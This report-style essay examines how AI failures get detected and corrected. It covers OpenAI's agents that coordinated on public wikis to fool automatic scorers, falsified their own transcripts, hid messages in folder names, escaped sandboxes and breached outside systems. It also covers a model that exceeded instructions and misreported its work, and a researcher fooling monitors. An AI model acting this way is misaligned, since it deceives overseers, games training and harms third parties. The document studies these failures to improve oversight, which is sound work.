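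Hugging Face's investigation offers some support for making capable models widely available. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack data because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company adds that this isn't an argument against safety filters on commercial models.

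OpenAI had supervised these agents less closely than it supervises its products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. When it later ran its product monitoring on some records of the attack, the monitoring flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that the normal ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold.

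If the company's own figures are right, part of the danger came from how OpenAI ran its private agents, and it could supervise them more closely without selling them.

### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face's records showed what the attackers did, but only OpenAI held the transcripts that showed the agents' motives. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts. These included the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem.

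They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had received impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to cheat. The agents' reasoning showed that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Someone looking only at Hugging Face's records might have guessed that they were after the answers. Wanting to fool the scorer is the more worrying motive for a developer that relies on automatic scoring to train its next model.

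Deeper access made a difference even within those six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they asked how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a project stage. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name.

The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in full, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also put false entries in their own transcripts. The investigators found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All were small tests and easy to notice, but an inspector can't assume that false entries from future systems will be as easy to notice.

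OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation and could redact private information. Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The investigation also didn't cover the earlier incidents in training.

That last omission matters a lot for alignment risk. OpenAI's own review found a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and some were rewarded for doing so. Customers and victims could not have discovered this, and the outside investigators weren't there to look for it. According to The Decoder, METR argues that investigators should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause, though it accepts that this could take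 weeks or months.

### Incidents that took longer to surface

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved files that weren't public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal records, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

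Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The team emailed the responsible agency's public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, and staff there saw the message the following afternoon.

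Insiders noticed first in this case, and the agency seems to have learned of the breach only from them. But OpenAI found it by going back through old records, apparently during the searches that followed the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found the breach much later or not at all.

Outsiders found related activity without OpenAI's records. Transluce, which later signed an evaluation agreement with the company, identified agents probing three other websites in May and June. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) reports that Transluce saw no evidence of a successful break-in and tied only two of the episodes directly to a group of agents attributed to OpenAI.

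In the German wiki incident, agents used the site as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. If the employees are right, secrecy delayed public knowledge of a failure that insiders had already noticed.

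The wiki also shows how quickly outsiders can find more sites once they know what to look for. Sydney Von Arx, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues pieced together the original posts. Within hours of the report's release, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how he gave the team's data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that by 9 September, six sets of investigators had traced the agents to more than ten sites that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

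No company had to approve these searches, which worked because the agents had left messages on public websites. But *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* notes that the original team had only the posts and not the agents' reasoning, which left gaps in the team's account of what the agents had done.

### The failures missing from the table

Any list of AI failures leaves out those that went unnoticed. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, found 18 previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used between May and July. In The Express Tribune (2026), he calls it "almost certain that there's more going on here that we just don't know about".

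The missing cases also distort the times in the table. Suppose two faults begin in June, and someone finds one after three days and the other after a year. A table drawn up in December would contain only the first, so detection would appear to take three days. We therefore can't learn from the table how quickly companies usually find faults in their private systems, or what share they find.

Private failures are probably more likely to be missing from the public record, because a private lab has no customers to complain. Most of the private cases above involved someone else's website or servers. The message board of May 2026 mostly stayed inside OpenAI, and the public learned about it through the investigation of a later attack.

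Disclosures also seem to arrive in clusters. Two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that its models had hacked real systems during tests. One company's public failure may have led the others to check their own records, or made it easier for them to admit what they already knew.

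The table contains no case of a model secretly corrupting its successor. That's only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such a fault wouldn't leave a message on a public wiki.

### Inspectors at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, mentioned earlier, depends less on failures becoming public. In a pilot between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents in-house. The companies gave it access to their best internal models and those models' raw reasoning. They also told it how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their systems were improving.

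METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The agents were weaker at stealth and strategy than at engineering.

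The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. A model has to do much of its planning in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR thought the models of the time would find such an attack very hard.

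METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop in the following months. Its assessment ended eight weeks before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another. This was the kind of unauthorised coordination an inspector would want to know about, though not quite a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started the agents itself. An inspection in March couldn't detect behaviour that began in May, however good the access. Evaluators who stay inside a company have a better chance of detecting it.

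METR openly acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the release of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. The four that stayed could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

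None of them could veto the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

### Four teams looking for a planted fault

Real incidents can't show how much access affects what observers notice, because employees, customers and inspectors also differ in skill and motive. An experiment at Anthropic came closer to isolating the effect of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for the user, and not to reveal this aim.

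The model had learned from invented documents that reward models supposedly prefer certain things, such as recipes containing chocolate. The finished model would then add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. A cook might find that odd but couldn't tell from the recipe that the model was trying to please a scoring system.

Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing what its objective was.

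| Teams | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's weights and training data, as well as its answers | All three found the objective |
| One team | The model's answers only | It didn't find the objective |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into revealing behaviour, and studying its internal workings. The fourth team had roughly the same access as a customer who rents a model over a network. Its failure fits the pattern in the real incidents, where outsiders could find bad behaviour but usually not its cause.

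This experiment is limited evidence. Only one team worked without the weights and training data, so its failure may partly reflect bad luck or a poor choice of methods. All four teams were looking for a problem, which most customers and busy employees are not. The planted objective was also unusually easy to trace, because the training data contained documents describing the behaviour the model would adopt. An objective that emerged by accident from thousands of rewards might leave nothing so easy to search for. The experiment shows that access to a model's weights and training data can reveal a fault that its answers alone may not, but it probably makes the search look easier than it would be in practice.

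### Rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, came closer to acting as each other's watchdogs. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual outer safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August in separate reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

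Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. But o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, did as well as Anthropic's models or better in much of the testing. Every model tested from either company, except o3, showed some tendency to flatter users or agree too readily. This suggested that the problem users had complained about in GPT-4o four months earlier wasn't unique to OpenAI.

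OpenAI's tests found a different trade-off, between refusing to answer and making mistakes. On questions designed to tempt models into inventing facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes. Claude would look better on a count of false answers alone, but its refusals might make it less useful to someone who needed an answer.

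The exchange supports Hadshar and Davidson's claim that rivals have the skill to find one another's faults. But it required cooperation, since each company had to relax safeguards for the other. Both companies judged released models mainly by how they behaved, as an expert customer might. Neither shared its training data or unreleased models, so the exchange couldn't show whether a rival would catch a fault in an automated researcher that its developer kept private.

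## Whether many buyers of one system check it independently

If a thousand firms rent the same automated researcher, the value of their checking depends on whether they all overlook the same things.

If ten buyers each miss half of a system's faults, and their misses are independent, a fault gets past all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that each buyer still misses half of all faults, but one fault in five is of a kind no buyer can detect. Each buyer then misses 37.5% of the other faults, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. If those misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all ten buyers is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375¹⁰, or almost exactly 20%.

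| Number of buyers | Share of faults they all miss, if errors are independent | Share they all miss, if one fault in five is hidden from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | 20.0% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so watching a single buyer wouldn't tell you which column applies. This makes correlated failure easy to underestimate. The one-in-five figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for firms that buy automated researchers.

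### Why buyers may miss the same faults

All customers of a research service use the same model and see only what it returns. The team that failed in Anthropic's auditing experiment had limited access, and ten more teams with the same access might have failed for the same reason.

Buyers may also rely on the same public tests. In 2025, OpenAI's release checks didn't cover flattery, and any number of firms running only those checks would have missed it too.

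A firm that receives more code than its staff can read will probably ask an AI to review it, and the cheapest choice is the model that wrote it. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models judged whether their own rewrites of old code preserved its behaviour. They approved 83 (31.7%) of the 262 rewrites that had changed it. Five models missed essentially none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. Models did somewhat better in *Broken by Default* (2026), recognising 70 of 89 security flaws in code they had written. Self-review is better than no review, but a thousand buyers using the same reviewer would tend to let the same errors through.

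Having a different model review the work may catch more errors. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is tentative because Song worked alone and had to discard one batch of records of uncertain origin.

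### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and use the output most of them produce. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

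Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because they appeared in programs from both universities. Different people had made the same subtle mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that ordinary testing removes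 the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered one small program, and in the original paper they concluded only that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

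Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw the circle passing through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

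Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the improvement came from the worst cases. One program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting can correct an error that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared errors somewhat more often. More accurate models also shared errors more often, even when they came from different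 companies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how similarity between models matters when one AI supervises another. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. They therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what the models' accuracy would produce, counting two different wrong answers as disagreement.

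Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). The bias remained after they controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions didn't seem to explain much of the trend. If the trend continues, AI reviewers' mistakes will become more alike as people come to depend on them more.

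Follow-ups in 2026 measured how much independence is lost. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Panels of people, simulated from the same human answers, were about twice as independent.

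The newest models' errors are no more independent than those of earlier models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Some of this overlap may come from errors in the tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong in a test of more than 12,000, but some of the "errors" on which the models agreed most were mistakes in the test itself. Nearly all these studies also use short questions with known answers. Their results apply more to a buyer who checks a research agent with another AI than to one who checks it with experienced staff.

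If one complaint is enough to start an investigation, only one buyer has to notice a problem, so a panel's majority vote is also the wrong comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A seller that looked into every lone complaint could therefore learn far more from its customers than one that waited for a consensus, though it would also have to investigate many false alarms.

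### Different work, different sellers

The best argument for having many buyers is that they use the system for different things. A weather service might notice that its rented agent handles old Fortran programs badly, which an AI company that never uses Fortran wouldn't see. Buyers can also check results against real-world outcomes. If an agent predicts that a compound will dissolve and it doesn't, the chemist learns that the prediction was wrong without needing a second AI to confirm it.

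Wider use matters most for rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks. A laboratory that runs 1,000 tasks has a 1% chance of triggering it. A thousand firms that each run 1,000 tasks will together trigger it about ten times. Even if the firms have no special skill and notice only one occurrence in ten, the chance that at least one firm notices the fault is about 63%.

Wider use is much less helpful for finding faults that appear only when the system works on its own successor, as in the earlier drug-company example. Rival AI developers are the buyers most likely to trigger those faults, so a ban on building competing models would exclude the buyers best placed to find them.

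Several competing sellers should provide more variety than several customers of one seller. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who use AI to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If twenty employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the employers used different models, about 20% got none. If all twenty used one model, they would reject the same 75%. Replace applicants with faults, and many sellers come out well ahead of one but a long way short of independence. (The comparison isn't perfect, since some applicants were probably unsuitable for the job.)

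Studies disagree about how much using models from different companies reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were correlated nearly as much among three Gemini models (0.40) as among leading models from different companies (0.42). Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. Adding five of these weaker models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled its independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8.

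A weaker model isn't necessarily a better reviewer, though. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. Weaker models are probably most useful for raising doubts for a stronger model or a person to examine.

### Who would bother to investigate?

Even a buyer who notices something odd may not investigate it. Suppose a fault costs each of a thousand firms $5,000, and finding its cause would cost $50,000. The investigation is worth $5 million to the firms as a group, but any firm that pays for it alone loses $45,000. It is therefore more sensible for each firm to run the job again than to investigate.

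Free-riding can prevent an investigation that would pay for itself. Suppose it costs half of what each firm would gain from the answer. Every firm would still prefer that another firm do the work, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If the firms are identical, each becomes indifferent between acting and waiting when the chance that nobody else acts is one half. With n firms, the chance that nobody investigates is then 0.5 raised to the power n/(n − 1). That chance rises with the number of buyers, from 25% with two firms to 46% with ten and almost 50% with a thousand.

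Real firms differ in how much they gain from finding and reporting a fault. A hospital may have too much at stake to wait for another buyer to do it, and a rival seller would be glad to publicise the fault. Safety researchers, such as the people who traced OpenAI's agents across public websites, investigate partly because it is their job. But a firm may also keep quiet because a report would reveal what it was working on, or because it fears losing access to the system.

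### What a shared reporting scheme would add

Buyers can detect some faults only by pooling their results. Suppose an unbiased system mislabels 2 training examples in every 1,000 and a biased one mislabels 3. A firm that checks 1,000 examples and finds three errors can't tell whether the cause is bias or chance. If a thousand firms each checked 1,000 examples from the biased system, they would find about 3,000 errors in total, compared with the 2,000 expected from an unbiased one. Chance would rarely move that total by more than 100.

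The seller could count the complaints, since it already receives them, but it has a commercial reason to play down what it finds. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want a standard form for reporting AI flaws, so that others can reproduce and rank them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that give legal protection to outside researchers who follow agreed rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to other organisations the flaw might affect.

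Publishing customers' reports of flaws is especially useful if leading models share mistakes. A flaw that a customer finds in one company's agent may well exist in its competitors' agents, so one report could lead to several repairs. Investigating would also take less work, because a firm could add its own example to an existing file instead of starting from nothing. Developers would need some time to fix a flaw before publication, because criminals could otherwise exploit it.

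A buyer would still need a reason to fill in the form. California's incident rules require developers, but not their customers, to report. A seller could offer rewards, as software companies do for security bugs, or a regulator could require large buyers to report certain failures. To cover faults in a seller's private research, the scheme would also need reports from the seller's employees and embedded evaluators.

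## How fast a failure can be corrected once it is found

After someone reports a fault, the developer has to confirm it, stop the system, find out what the system has affected, and repair or replace the system. How long this takes depends largely on who holds the model weights and who relies on the system.

| Step | Private system | Rented research service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
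| Confirm the fault | Staff have the transcripts, weights and training data | Customers see symptoms; the seller has to find the cause | Anyone can study the weights, though usually not the training data |
| Stop the system | The developer halts its own copies | The seller can cut off every customer at once | Each holder has to stop its own copies |
| Find what it affected | One company searches its own records | The seller and each customer search separately | Nobody has a full list of who holds a copy |
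| Repair or replace it | The developer retrains it or goes back to an older model | The seller changes it for everyone; customers may have to redo work | The maker can publish a better version, but the old one stays in use |

In principle, a private developer can correct a failure most easily, since it holds the evidence and needs nobody's permission to act. But it can still repair the wrong thing. When OpenAI's security team dealt with the agents that had taken over an internal server in July 2026, it blocked a route they had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the agents' message board. These repairs did not address the fault, which was in the agents, and by 8 July, according to OpenAI, agents had made a new board by hiding messages in folder names.

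OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 68 days after an agent left the first note. It then quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the stricter rule the company now has for stopping its agents. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

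The company responded better to failures in another internal model, trained to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff suspended access to the model after seeing failures that the existing tests had missed. They then turned those failures into new tests, worked on the model's alignment and added monitoring.

A seller can stop a rented service just as quickly, but doing so also disrupts its customers' work. A drug company halfway through an analysis needs another tool to finish it, so a seller might give customers several weeks to switch. They can use an older model instead if it doesn't have the same fault.

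A developer cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open-weight model in July 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

### Faults that outlast the system

Switching off an automated researcher doesn't undo what it has already passed on to other models.

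Suppose that in January the grading agent in the code-filter project starts giving high marks to files that suit its own aims. In March the company trains a new model on the filtered code, and in April that model helps write the safety tests for the next one. In May the company discovers the problem and deletes the agent, but it still has the model and the tests. To be safe, it would have to grade the files again, retrain the model and replace the tests, or else go back to the last model it trained before January and lose months of progress. A developer with a short lead would be tempted to decide that the damage was minor.

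Searching the training data for bad files might not be enough either. In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors had one model, the teacher, display a trait such as an obsession with cats while it generated unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those lists. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, even though the lists never mentioned cats. The researchers called this subliminal learning and reported that misalignment could also pass from teacher to student this way.

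Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated training data, depended on the two starting from the same base model or very closely matched ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Another team found it in a small Gemma model. According to the paper, the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. If so, developers who train the whole model may have less reason to worry about it.

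Because this kind of inheritance requires a shared base model, it is most likely within one company, or among customers who adapt the same seller's model by training it on that model's outputs. A rival that trained a different base model on those outputs would probably be safer from hidden traits, but it could still copy visible faults.

An ordinary mistake can also affect several models. A post called *AI News* reports that OpenAI accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released GPT-5 models during training. OpenAI's policy forbids such grading, which could in theory teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The company said it had found no clear evidence of harm.

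One precaution is to keep a new model out of research until people have had time to examine it. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides what qualifies. The exemption speeds up safety work but also gives an unexamined model a chance to tamper with safety tests.

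Fourteen days is also short compared with the 68 days OpenAI took to begin stopping its agents. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which is closer to the time OpenAI took.

### Counting copy-days

Suppose a private lab runs 1,000 copies of a faulty system and stops them all one day after noticing the fault. Suppose also that firms in a market together run 10,000 copies, notice the fault on day 5 and retire the copies evenly over the next 30 days. The firms' copies run for 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 copy-days (one copy running for one day) before anyone notices and 10,000 × 30 / 2 = 150,000 while they are being retired, for a total of 200,000.

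If the private lab takes T days to notice, its total is 1,000 × (T + 1), so it does worse than the market only if T is more than 199.

These numbers are invented, and changing just one of them can change the answer a lot.

| What changes | Market's copy-days | Private lab does worse if it takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200,000 | 199 days |
| The seller switches off every copy one day after noticing | 60,000 | 59 days |
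| The private lab also runs 10,000 copies | 200,000 | 19 days |
| Firms never retire one copy in ten | Keeps growing | It never does worse |

In the original example, three quarters of the market's exposure comes after someone notices the fault. Noticing it on day 1 instead of day 5 would prevent 40,000 copy-days of exposure, while switching everything off in a day would prevent 140,000. Selling to many customers therefore reduces safety much less if the seller can withdraw a model quickly than if it lets customers stop using the model gradually.

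OpenAI's 68 days fall between the first two thresholds, so an equally slow private lab would do better than a market that took a month to retire its copies, but slightly worse than a seller that acted within a day.

The last row is the closest to what happens with downloaded weights. Firms never retire 1,000 of their copies, which is as many as the private lab runs in total, so the market's total copy-days stay higher than the lab's even if the lab never notices its fault.

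Counting copy-days also gives all work the same weight, however dangerous it is. A copy that chooses training data for its successor could do more lasting harm than a hundred copies doing accounts. If each private copy-day were ten times as harmful as one in the market, the 199-day threshold would fall to 19 days. A ban on building rival models would make this weighting more appropriate by keeping the market's copies away from the most sensitive work.

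### Pauses and withdrawals in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped or delayed important work in 2026, for quite different reasons.

| What happened | Cause | How long | Known cost | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 | A US export-control order after a report of a way around its safeguards | 12 June to 1 July | Every user lost access; the repair blocked more harmless requests | Restored; Fable 5.2 followed in November |
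| OpenAI paused training in August | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | "Great cost and delays", and extra computing for monitoring | Ended |
| OpenAI paused training in September | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error | 11 days | Lost training time | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
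| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done | Cancelled for good | A missed October release | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | More security and alignment work, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks, from November to January | "Costly delays" | Still delayed |

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

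Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more ordinary coding requests, which Anthropic passed to its older Opus 4.8 model. One group of testers reported much lower coding scores afterwards, though IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified them. A filter like this helps when a model answers dangerous requests, but it would do much less about a model with its own aims, which might misbehave on an innocent request.

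OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI hasn't said what the delay cost, but it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, when the company published its account of the Hugging Face attack.

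During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

Outsiders had less chance to check the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The company was also still working out what its agents had affected. By late October it had told more than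 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company would look for the root cause and use training that rewards the right behaviour. OpenAI also planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. That makes sense if the fault came from later training, but if it came from the base, the successors could inherit it. A leftover fault would matter more in GPT-6.2 Astra, which InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development.

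On 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations, Anthropic said in a post that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November it went further and delayed pre-training of its next model. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

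As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the length of that delay, because only the company knew its original schedule. Tech Trenches still accepts that something was probably delayed. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

### Did customers slow the decision?

Fable 5 is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a model that customers already relied on, and Anthropic did so under a government order. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It may have been right about this bypass, since its tests found that weaker models could do the same things. But a seller could make the same argument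 about a more serious fault, and the argument gets stronger as the number of customers grows.

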